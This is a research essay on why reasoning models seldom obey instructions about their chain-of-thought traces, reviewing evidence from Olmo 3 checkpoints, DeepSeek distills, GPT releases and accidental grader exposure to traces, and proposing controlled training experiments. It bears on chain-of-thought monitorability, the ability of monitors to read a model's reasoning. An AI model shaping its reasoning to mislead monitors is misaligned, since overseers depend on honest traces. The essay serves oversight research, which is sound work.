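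None of these experiments measured how quickly a model learns to follow a trace instruction without already having the underlying skill. Researchers could test this by inventing a format that the model can't produce even in its answers, then training it to use that format in traces with the same number of examples. If the model learned the invented format as quickly as capitals or JSON, the speed of recovery would be weak evidence of whether the old ability had survived.

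## Which stage of training brings the low compliance

Light retraining can raise trace compliance to some extent, but this doesn't show where the low compliance came from. Most reasoning models have gone through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, often preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning. Any of these stages could have lowered compliance, or it could have been low from the start.

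### Scoring one model after every stage

The ideal evidence would be a single model tested on the same trace instructions after each stage. The total change then splits into the changes at each step:

$$T_{\text{RL}} - T_{\text{base}} = (T_{\text{SFT}} - T_{\text{base}}) + (T_{\text{pref}} - T_{\text{SFT}}) + (T_{\text{RL}} - T_{\text{pref}}),$$

where $T_{\text{base}}$ is trace compliance after pretraining and the other terms are the scores after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

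Even with all four scores, we could easily attribute the low compliance to the wrong stage, because the loss in percentage points depends on the order of the stages. Suppose trace compliance starts at 40%, and imitation and reinforcement learning each cut it to a tenth of its previous value. If imitation comes first, compliance falls from 40% to 4% and then to 0.4%. Imitation seems to cause 36 of the 39.6 points lost, but reinforcement learning would have removed 36 points if it had come first. Comparing ratios avoids this problem but requires a large test. On ReasonIF's 300 items, 0.4% is about one compliant trace, so the test couldn't detect a further tenfold fall.

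### The Olmo 3 models

Few developers release the intermediate versions of their models, but the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 of the 7-billion-parameter versions to study where in training a model's outputs become less varied. The same versions would suit a study of trace compliance, and the table lists the most useful comparisons.

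| Comparison | What changes between the two models |
|---|---|
| Base and Think-SFT | Imitation of about 2.3 million traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Think-SFT and Think-DPO | Preference tuning on about 200,000 pairs of responses |
| Think-DPO and Think | Reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks |
| Base and RL-Zero-Math | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no imitation or preference tuning |
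| RL-Zero-Math and RL-Zero-IF | The training task, mathematics or precise instruction following |

The third comparison does not isolate the effect of outcome-only training on mathematics and code. According to *Olmo 3*, the prompts for this stage come from domains with and without checkable answers, and the Think datasets as a whole also target instruction following and general conversation. This stage could therefore train the model to follow instructions in its answers while it practises reasoning.

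*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also runs the three Think models with a pre-filled empty trace, so that they answer without thinking. Researchers could give these models formatting rules for an explanation, with and without thinking, to see at which stage obedience in the trace starts to differ from obedience in the answer.

We have no usable figures for trace compliance after each of the Think stages, although someone may have measured it. Van Deventer and colleagues found that a larger model in the same series, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, averaged 2.9% compliance after all its training. Compliance may already have been about that low after the imitation stage, since DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models that supplied the traces, ignored most trace instructions. But we can't tell from a single final score whether compliance fell early, fell late or didn't fall at all.

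### Reinforcement learning without imitation

The most direct evidence of a fall in compliance comes from the RL-Zero branch. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that the CoTControl score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math dropped by more than a factor of ten over the course of reinforcement learning. Tests of finished models can't show such a change. No one had trained this model to imitate another model's traces after pretraining, so that kind of imitation can't have caused the drop.

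A tenfold drop could be small in percentage points. Compliance might have gone from 50% to under 5%, or from 5% to under 0.5%. The best of the 13 reasoning models that OpenAI tested on CoTControl scored 15.4%. If the Olmo model had started at that level, it could have lost at most about 15 points, far less than the 59-point gap between traces and outputs in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without scores for the Olmo model's answers over the same run, we also can't tell whether it became less obedient only in its traces or in its answers too.

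Longer traces could account for much of the drop. Suppose each sentence of a trace obeys its instruction independently with probability $q$. Compliance then falls tenfold when the trace grows by

$$\Delta n = \frac{\ln 10}{-\ln q}$$

sentences. That is about 76 extra sentences if $q$ is 0.97, and about 229 if $q$ is 0.99. Training on mathematics could plausibly lengthen a model's traces that much. A pretrained model that solves a problem in two lines will often avoid a forbidden word without trying, so some of its early compliance may have been accidental. OpenAI also found that models complied less when they were allowed to think for longer, which makes it more important to compare the checkpoints at equal trace lengths.

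If the drop remains after adjusting for length, it will count against the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model forget the obedience it learned in supervised fine-tuning. The Olmo model had no supervised fine-tuning stage, so it could only have lost whatever ability it gained in pretraining. RL-Zero-IF started from the same base but trained on following instructions, so a similar drop in both models would suggest that the training task matters little.

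OpenAI also states more generally that trace compliance decreases with additional post-training. This fits the Olmo result, but post-training covers everything after pretraining, including imitation and preference tuning, so the statement isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear how far one unusual run applies to ordinary reasoning models, because developers usually do supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. If compliance is already down to 3% after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning can lower it by at most 3 percentage points.

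### Imitation without reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses and gave it no reinforcement learning of its own. It is one of the six models that Kwon and colleagues tested on ReasonIF.

The model's trace compliance was between about 5% and 25%. The upper limit is the score of the best of the six models. The lower limit comes from the 52 language items. Every model obeyed more than 27% of them, which means at least 15, or 5% of the benchmark's 300 items.

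The low score is probably not due to confusion about where the trace begins. Naming the markers around the trace in the prompt did not significantly improve the score of this model or of a larger Llama model that also imitates DeepSeek-R1. Only one other model showed no significant improvement.

A model can therefore have low trace compliance without any reinforcement learning of its own. But reinforcement learning may still be the original cause, because DeepSeek-R1 went through a great deal of it. If that training determined how DeepSeek-R1 writes its traces, a model that copies those traces would learn to write the same way.

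Copying the traces is not quite the same as copying disobedience, though. To learn disobedience directly, the student would need examples in which the user gave a trace instruction and DeepSeek-R1 ignored it. If the training prompts are ordinary problems, there are few such examples. The student minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z, a \mid x)\big],$$

and if no prompt $x$ contains a trace instruction, two students can have exactly the same loss even though one would obey such an instruction and the other would not. Imitation then leaves obedience as unprotected as an outcome-only reward does. What the student does learn is to write one style of trace very reliably, and it may go on writing in that style when someone asks for another.

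This makes it harder to attribute the low compliance to DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. Even a perfectly obedient teacher might produce a disobedient student if its traces never showed it responding to an instruction about its reasoning text. The student may also have had little control over its own reasoning text before it was trained on those traces. Kwon and colleagues can't rule this out because they did not test the Qwen model from which DeepSeek-AI made the student.

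They also did not test AceReason-Nemotron-14B, the version of this model with added reinforcement learning. If its compliance were much lower at the same trace length, reinforcement learning would have reduced compliance further. About equal scores would mean that reinforcement learning added little to the drop already caused by imitation.

The Olmo and DeepSeek results are compatible. RL-Zero-Math had no imitation stage, and its compliance score fell more than tenfold, so it must have ended below 10%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also scored low, though it had no reinforcement learning stage. So a model's compliance can be low even if its own training lacks either one of these stages. In an ordinary pipeline, which includes both, either could be the main cause.

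### Compliance across commercial releases

Trace compliance has risen across OpenAI's newer models. If reinforcement learning lowers compliance, and developers use more reinforcement learning in each new model, it should have fallen. Nishimura-Gasparian cites CoTControl scores of 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and notes that OpenAI seems at least slightly unsure how this happened. Later figures are higher still, but they were reported differently.

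| Model | Trace compliance | Traces included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | All lengths |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.0% | All lengths |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% | All lengths |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | About 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |

The scores in the table are not all directly comparable. Those for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol are almost equal, but one covers traces of every length and the other only fairly short ones. The two scores for GPT-5.2 show how much this difference affects the result.

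Shorter traces could even explain the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. If all these models obeyed in 25% of short traces and 0.2% of long ones, increasing the share of short traces from 10% to 60% would raise the overall score from 2.7% to 15.1%, close to the published figures. The obedience rates and trace shares in this example are invented to show the size of the possible effect. Testing this explanation would require the scores of all three models by trace length.

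The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra is much better because it uses traces of similar length. Astra's odds of compliance (compliant traces divided by non-compliant ones) were about eight times Sol's. OpenAI confirms the direction of the change, listing Astra's greater control over its reasoning among the main safety findings. However, according to the system card, its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones first released. The two models may also have produced traces of this length on different questions. If Astra generally writes less, its 1,000-token traces will tend to come from harder questions, where models usually obey less, so the true improvement would be larger than the measured one.

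So what does a rise do to the claim that more reinforcement learning lowers compliance? It refutes the claim that decline is inevitable. It doesn't refute the claim that reinforcement learning lowers compliance when everything else stays the same, because everything else did not stay the same. In log-odds, the change from one release to the next is

$$\Delta \log\frac{T}{1-T} = -c\,\Delta(\text{reinforcement learning}) + \Delta(\text{everything else}),$$

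and the scores reveal only the sum. Without knowing how much reinforcement learning each model received, we can't estimate $c$, or even be sure that the amount increased.

Model size may also have changed. OpenAI found that larger models in two open-weight families had somewhat better control over their reasoning traces, although the advantage tapered off among the largest, and Nishimura-Gasparian also found that compliance rose with size. A rise in overall score across releases may not mean that models have become more obedient in every respect. Among the twelve models that Van Deventer and colleagues compared, those that did better on addition and style instructions tended to do worse on suppression.

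The architecture may also have changed. Forkast, a news site, gives the same scores for Sol and Astra and reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more computation internally before it writes each token. If so, Astra may depend less on the wording of its trace and be freer to change it on request. This is speculation, but if it is true, the jump is poor evidence for or against an effect of reinforcement learning.

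Still, anyone can reconcile any rise with the claim by assuming that something else changed and had a large enough opposite effect. Until someone measures that effect, the claim is of little use for predicting the next release, and the evidence for it has to come from runs like the Olmo one, where researchers followed a single model.

### When graders saw the trace by mistake

Training can also reward the contents of the trace by accident. OpenAI says it avoids putting direct training pressure on the traces of its frontier models. But it accidentally exposed traces to its graders, the language models that help set the rewards, while training GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and two mini models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. Redwood Research reports that graders at Anthropic had access to the traces in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6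 and Sonnet 4.6.

These accidents look like natural experiments on the first explanation. If compliance is low because graders don't see the trace during training, models whose graders did see it might comply more. The reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are not among the affected OpenAI models, so if the published scores belong to those versions, the known errors can't explain the rise from 2.6% to 15.4%.

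They are weak as experiments, though, mainly because a grader that can see a trace doesn't necessarily reward compliance. It may score the quality or safety of the response and give little weight to the reasoning. If the prompt contains no instruction about the trace, there is no compliance to reward, and any effect could only be indirect, for instance if graders gave higher scores to traces that read more like ordinary replies.

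The exposure was also limited. In the toy model from the first explanation, complying lowers the expected reward by 0.05, where a correct answer is worth 1. If graders rewarded compliance in 8% of episodes, they would have to add

$$\frac{0.05}{0.08} = 0.625$$

each time just to cancel that cost. A grader that happened to prefer a tidy trace would hardly give it more than half the value of a correct answer. So if the affected models turned out to obey no more than others, that would say little against the first explanation.

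A suitable comparison is just as hard to find. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 differ in whether graders saw the traces, but they also differ in many other ways. The three Anthropic models had the same rate of exposure, so comparing them with each other can't show its effect.

Even a model with no known exposure may not be a clean control. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' traces out of training. OpenAI then scanned its past runs and found the errors. Other developers may have made the same mistake without noticing.

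OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability from accidentally exposing reasoning traces to graders, though it could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. Monitorability is how much a monitor can learn from a trace, and it could stay the same while a model became better or worse at following an instruction such as writing its trace in capitals. To learn whether the exposures affected compliance, a developer would have to repeat part of an affected run with the traces hidden from the graders, then give both versions of the model the same instructions about their traces. DeepSeek-AI's test of its language reward, which compared training with and without that reward, is closer to this design than any of the accidental exposures.

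## Training experiments that would separate the explanations

Experiments that start from the same model and each change one feature of the training could separate most of the four explanations. Researchers have already run parts of such a study, usually to answer other questions.

### The starting checkpoint

The starting model should come straight from supervised fine-tuning and already follow about half of its trace instructions, so that a fall is easy to detect. Researchers would need about 350 traces per checkpoint to tell a tenfold fall from chance if the model starts at 3% compliance, but fewer than 20 if it starts at 50%. Starting near 50% also leaves room for compliance to rise.

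Starting with a model that rarely follows instructions about its reasoning would also undermine any arm of the study that rewards compliance, because the model would produce too few compliant traces for the reward to reinforce. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) avoids this problem by rewriting a failed attempt's instructions to match the constraints the attempt did satisfy. But that would give one arm different prompts from the others, so starting with a more obedient model is simpler.

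Researchers could create such a model by adding obedient traces to the fine-tuning data. METR made these by editing ordinary traces. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to rewrite DeepSeek-R1's traces for grade-school mathematics so that each followed an instruction, such as reasoning in a bullet-point plan or in the voice of Albert Einstein (*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*). Obedience learned from a thousand such examples may wear off unusually fast. Researchers could check this by repeating the main comparison starting from a second model that reached the same compliance through much longer fine-tuning.

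### Outcome reward, with and without a reward for the trace

Every arm should train on the same checkable problems, in the same order and for the same number of steps. The baseline arm rewards only a correct final answer. Another arm adds a bonus when the reasoning text follows the instructions about it.

The closest published comparison is *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025). The researchers translated GSM8K into five languages and used GRPO to train small instruction-following models on the translations. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on the Ukrainian problems.

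| Training | Accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words in the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Added reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| Added bonus if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1 | 85.0 |
| Correct answers only, discarding mostly English responses | 63.8 | 88.0 |

With rewards only for correct answers, the model switched to English between about steps 100 and 250, as its accuracy jumped. English reasoning led to the right answer more often, so GRPO reinforced it. Problem difficulty also affected the switch. After 2,000 steps on Korean grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean, but the figure was 14.5% when the training also included harder problems.

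The first explanation requires that keeping to the requested form lowers the model's accuracy, and that seems to have happened here. A lack of rehearsal doesn't fit well, because every prompt was in Ukrainian and the model practised reasoning in Ukrainian from the start. The models also had no separate thinking markers, so the switch can't depend on a special register for reasoning traces.

However, the question only implied the language, so the experiment did not test whether the model obeys an explicit instruction about its reasoning text. The result also varied between models. After the same training on Ukrainian problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reasoned almost entirely in Ukrainian.

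### Rehearsal of answers and rehearsal of traces

In the answer-rehearsal arm, some prompts would contain instructions about the answer, and the model would earn a reward for following them. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable reward, which checks only that the reasoning is enclosed in tags and that the answer satisfies all its constraints. This training need not make the model worse at mathematics, since *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning significantly improved instruction following in reasoning models while maintaining their reasoning performance.

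The trace-rehearsal arm would mix supervised examples of reasoning traces that follow instructions into the reinforcement learning. Puerto and colleagues tested supervised practice without any reinforcement learning on six Qwen3 and Phi 4 models. They trained 18 versions of each model and used a development set to pick the one with the best trace compliance and the one with the best answer compliance.

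The version of Qwen3-8B with the best trace compliance followed 76.3% of IFEval's instructions in its traces, up from 39.3%, although its training had not covered those types of instruction. But its answer compliance fell from 87.0% to 47.5%, and its accuracy on MathIF's problems fell from 41.0% to 16.6%. The researchers think overfitting to a small training set is a likely cause. A trace-rehearsal arm could close the gap between traces and answers partly by making the answers worse, so anyone running one needs to report both compliance scores.

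The version with the best answer compliance scored 84.7% in its answers, slightly below the original model, and 38.0% in its traces, almost the same as the original. Since training had not improved its answer compliance, the trace score doesn't show that practice with answers fails to carry over to traces.

Both rehearsal arms give the model extra training examples, which could affect compliance whatever they contain. The baseline arm should therefore include the same number of extra examples, without formatting instructions.

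### A limit on trace length

Another arm would stop traces from growing during training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) even shortened them, by training GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions with a reward that favoured short traces when the answer was correct. After 200 steps, the median trace length had fallen from 681 to 230 tokens, and compliance with CoTControl's instructions had risen from 3.17% to 9.05%.

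Shorter traces have fewer chances to break a rule. To allow for this, Anwar and colleagues used an average relationship that the CoTControl study had found between compliance $C$ and trace length $L$,

$$C(L) \propto L^{-0.368}.$$

By this rule, the shortening alone would multiply compliance by $(681/230)^{0.368} \approx 1.49$ and raise it to about 4.7%, which accounts for only about a quarter of the observed increase. After adjusting for length, compliance was still 6.07%, almost twice its original level. The exponent may not suit this model, but it would have to be about −0.97 for length to explain the whole rise.

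The remainder could come from a terser style, a closer focus on the prompt or something else in the training. A matching run without the length penalty would have helped narrow this down. The penalty also reduced accuracy on AIME from 77.9% to 58.8%. A cap near the starting model's usual length would be a better test, because it would keep traces from growing without forcing the model to leave out steps it already used.

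### Swapping the markers

The last arm needs no additional training. Researchers would take the checkpoints from the baseline arm and replace the markers that open a trace with those that open an ordinary reply. The model would then solve the same problem under the same instruction, but in its reply to the user, without writing a trace first.

Some models may write only a short solution after a reply marker, so researchers should score both texts only up to the same number of tokens.

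### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predicted effect of reinforcement learning on trace compliance. For the marker swap, it gives the change when researchers swap the markers in a finished model.

| Arm | Reward ignores the trace | Lack of rehearsal | Different register | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | Falls if obeying costs accuracy, otherwise drifts | Falls | Falls if traces become less like replies | Falls as traces grow |
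| Added trace reward | Holds or rises | Holds or rises | Rises, perhaps only for rewarded instructions | Rises mainly in short traces |
| Answer rehearsal | Still falls | Falls less if traces and answers share a skill | Still falls | Still falls |
| Trace rehearsal | Falls less | Holds | Holds for practised instructions | Holds at practised lengths |
| Length cap | Still falls | Still falls | Still falls | Hardly falls |
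| Swapped markers | Little change | Little change | Rises sharply | Little change at equal length |

If compliance in traces keeps falling even though the model practices following instructions in its answers, this rules out very little. Even the forgetting explanation is consistent with that result, since obedience in traces and in answers may be separate skills. It would be more informative if the practice kept compliance in traces from falling. The two kinds of obedience would then have to share a skill, which would count against a sharp difference in register between traces and answers.

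All four explanations predict that trace rehearsal will help, so its overall effect does little to distinguish them. Where it helps is more informative. If the model improved even on unpractised instructions, but the improvement disappeared in long traces, that would point to length as the cause. If the improvement held in long traces but was limited to practised instructions, that would fit the model having learned to control the register of its reasoning one format at a time.

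The length cap imperfectly separates long reasoning from the other explanations, because a model that writes shorter traces may also change less during training and so forget less. Researchers should therefore check whether the capped model stayed closer to its starting point than the uncapped model did.

The marker swap is the clearest test of the register explanation, but the reward explanation could also explain a rise in obedience. Reinforcement learning might build habits that appear only after the thinking marker, and swapping the marker would then avoid them. Running the swap on the starting checkpoint, before reinforcement learning, can distinguish the two explanations. The swap should already help there if the difference in register dates from supervised fine-tuning. If outcome rewards created the habits, the benefit should be small at first and grow during training.

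### Why a trace reward is also rehearsal

Adding a reward for compliance would also give the model continued practice at obeying. Compliance should therefore stay high whether the missing reward or forgetting caused the original fall, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The overlap is exact in the mathematics. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's trace $z$ obeys the instruction in prompt $x$. A reward of 1 for obeying and 0 otherwise changes the parameters in the direction

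$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\big|\, z \text{ obeys}\big].$$

The expectation on the right is the update from supervised training on the model's own obedient traces. Rewarding compliance therefore gives the same update, scaled by how often the model already obeys.

The Ukrainian experiment has this problem too. Discarding responses that were mostly in English worked about as well as rewarding Ukrainian, but with either method the model keeps training on Ukrainian text.

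### A better contrast

A more useful design would divide the instructions into three groups within a single training run. Researchers would include the first group in the training prompts and reward the model for following them, include the second without rewarding compliance, and leave out the third.

| Instructions during training | If outcome rewards select against obedience | If obedience fades without practice |
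|---|---|---|
| Present and rewarded | Holds | Holds |
| Present but not rewarded | Falls fastest | Falls no faster than absent instructions |
| Absent | Falls slowly, or drifts | Falls |

The two explanations predict different results for unrewarded instructions. When obeying lowers accuracy, GRPO can select against obedience only on prompts that contain an instruction. In the toy model used for the first explanation, if a third of the prompts contain unrewarded instructions and obeying them lowers accuracy by five points, compliance with them falls from 60% to about 50% over 100 updates, while compliance with instructions that never appear in training stays at 60%. Lack of practice can't produce that difference, because the model has more chances to practise the instructions that appear.

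Researchers can make this test more precise by measuring, before training, how much obeying each instruction lowers accuracy. They would begin some reasoning traces with text that follows the instruction and others with ordinary text of the same length, then compare accuracy. If outcome rewards cause the decline in obedience, it should be largest for the instructions that lower accuracy most. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern if the cause is forgetting.

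Related instructions, such as writing in capitals and writing in lowercase, belong in the same group because practice on one seemed to carry over to the other in Nishimura-Gasparian's study. Each group should include suppression, addition and style instructions, because Van Deventer and colleagues found that suppression behaves differently from the other two. Rotating the groups across three runs would prevent an easy set of instructions from biasing the result.

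Another experiment could vary when the model trains on examples of obeying instructions about its reasoning text. Two arms would use the same examples, but one would use them all before reinforcement learning and the other would spread them throughout it. Neither arm would reward compliance, so a missing reward couldn't explain a difference between them. If compliance fell only in the first arm, continued practice would evidently be enough to preserve it. This would not prove that forgetting caused the fall, because practice can also offset other pressures. But if compliance held equally well in both arms, the forgetting explanation would be doubtful.

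### What to measure

Researchers should measure how often the model follows instructions about its reasoning text, using the same test prompts at each checkpoint. Checkpoints should be about 25 steps apart at first, since Llama stopped reasoning in Ukrainian within roughly 150 steps. A sudden drop would suggest that one habit, such as a fixed opening, has taken over, while a gradual decline would look more like forgetting.

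The experiments should also measure the rate of first violations at each position in the trace. This would help to distinguish a real decline in obedience as the trace goes on from the extra chances to fail in a longer trace.

Researchers can track the opening words by calculating the probability of each possible first token with and without the instruction. This requires access to the model's probabilities, and Van Deventer and colleagues had to leave out GLM-5.2 because its interface did not return them. If reinforcement learning mainly trains the model to open its reasoning with set words, compliance should fall on instructions that constrain the first word but not on others.

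Distance from the starting model $\pi_0$ is the average divergence per token,

$$D_k = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_k}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|}\log\frac{\pi_k(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})}{\pi_0(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})}\right],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the model at checkpoint $k$. Researchers should calculate it on the prompts that test compliance rather than on the training problems. If forgetting is the cause, arms that moved equally far should have lost roughly equal amounts of compliance, unless they included practice.

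Researchers should compare attention to the words of the instruction at the same position in the trace over the course of training. If that attention falls, the model has changed how it treats the instruction.

Answer compliance serves as a control for a general loss of obedience. The relevant quantity is

$$(T_{\text{end}}-T_{\text{start}})-(A_{\text{end}}-A_{\text{start}}),$$

where $T$ and $A$ are trace and answer compliance for the same rules.

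### How many traces and how many runs

METR's fine-tuning study provides a realistic effect to plan for, a rise in average compliance from 2.9% to 8.8%. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference between two arms, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent traces in each arm is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times(0.0282+0.0803)}{0.059^2} \approx 245.$$

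250 traces per arm is a reasonable minimum, though a more cautious version of the formula, which allows for the small number of successes, gives about 280.

Traces are not independent when several of them answer the same question. Van Deventer and colleagues, for example, used 30 questions per task in their prefilling test and sampled five traces for each condition. If $m$ traces share each question and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, the required number grows by a factor of

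$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With five traces per question and a correlation of 0.3 between traces from the same question, the required number of traces rises by a factor of 2.2, so each arm needs about 550 traces from 110 questions. Using 250 different questions with one trace each would require fewer traces.

These numbers are enough to compare two trained models, but not two ways of training. Another run of the same method with a different random seed might give a different result, and more test traces can't reduce that uncertainty. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, detecting an average difference of $\Delta$ takes about

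$$K = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per arm. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a difference of 10, this gives four runs, or about six after allowing for the fact that so few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The number can be far higher for a single instruction. In the study of minimal edits, compliance with the request for capitals varied by 29 points between GRPO runs. At that level of variation, detecting a 20-point difference would take 33 runs per arm. Researchers should therefore choose an average over many instructions as their main result before they begin.

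### Confounds and combined causes

Arms can differ in how much mathematics the model learns. In the Ukrainian experiment, the runs that preserved the language gained only about half as much accuracy as the baseline run. A model that learns less may also change less, which would by itself protect compliance. Researchers should therefore compare the arms at the same accuracy as well as after the same number of steps.

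The temperature used to sample training responses also matters. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports that lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8, which makes word choice less random, kept 81.2% of Llama's words in Ukrainian without any language reward. If one arm used a different temperature, the effect of temperature could be mistaken for that of the reward or the rehearsal.

Researchers should control for difficulty separately in training and in testing. The Korean result shows that all arms must train on the same mixture of easy and hard problems. At test time, researchers should compare compliance on the same questions, and then again within groups of similar trace length.

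The causes may also interact. Longer traces make obedient rollouts rarer, which weakens a trace reward, and a model that has moved far from its starting point may also write its reasoning in a more distinct style. Detecting such interactions requires experimental arms that combine two changes, such as a length cap and trace rehearsal.

Odds are a better scale than percentages for judging these combinations. Suppose compliance ends at 10% in the baseline arm, 25% with the cap and 30% with rehearsal. The cap has then tripled the odds of compliance, and rehearsal has multiplied them by about 3.9. If the two act independently on the odds, compliance in the combined arm should reach about 56%. A much lower figure would suggest that they partly fix the same problem, while a much higher one would suggest that each works better when the other is present.

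Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many traces and runs as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because there are four arms instead of two and each needs about twice as many. A first study might therefore test only one combination and use a small open model, for which dozens of runs are affordable.
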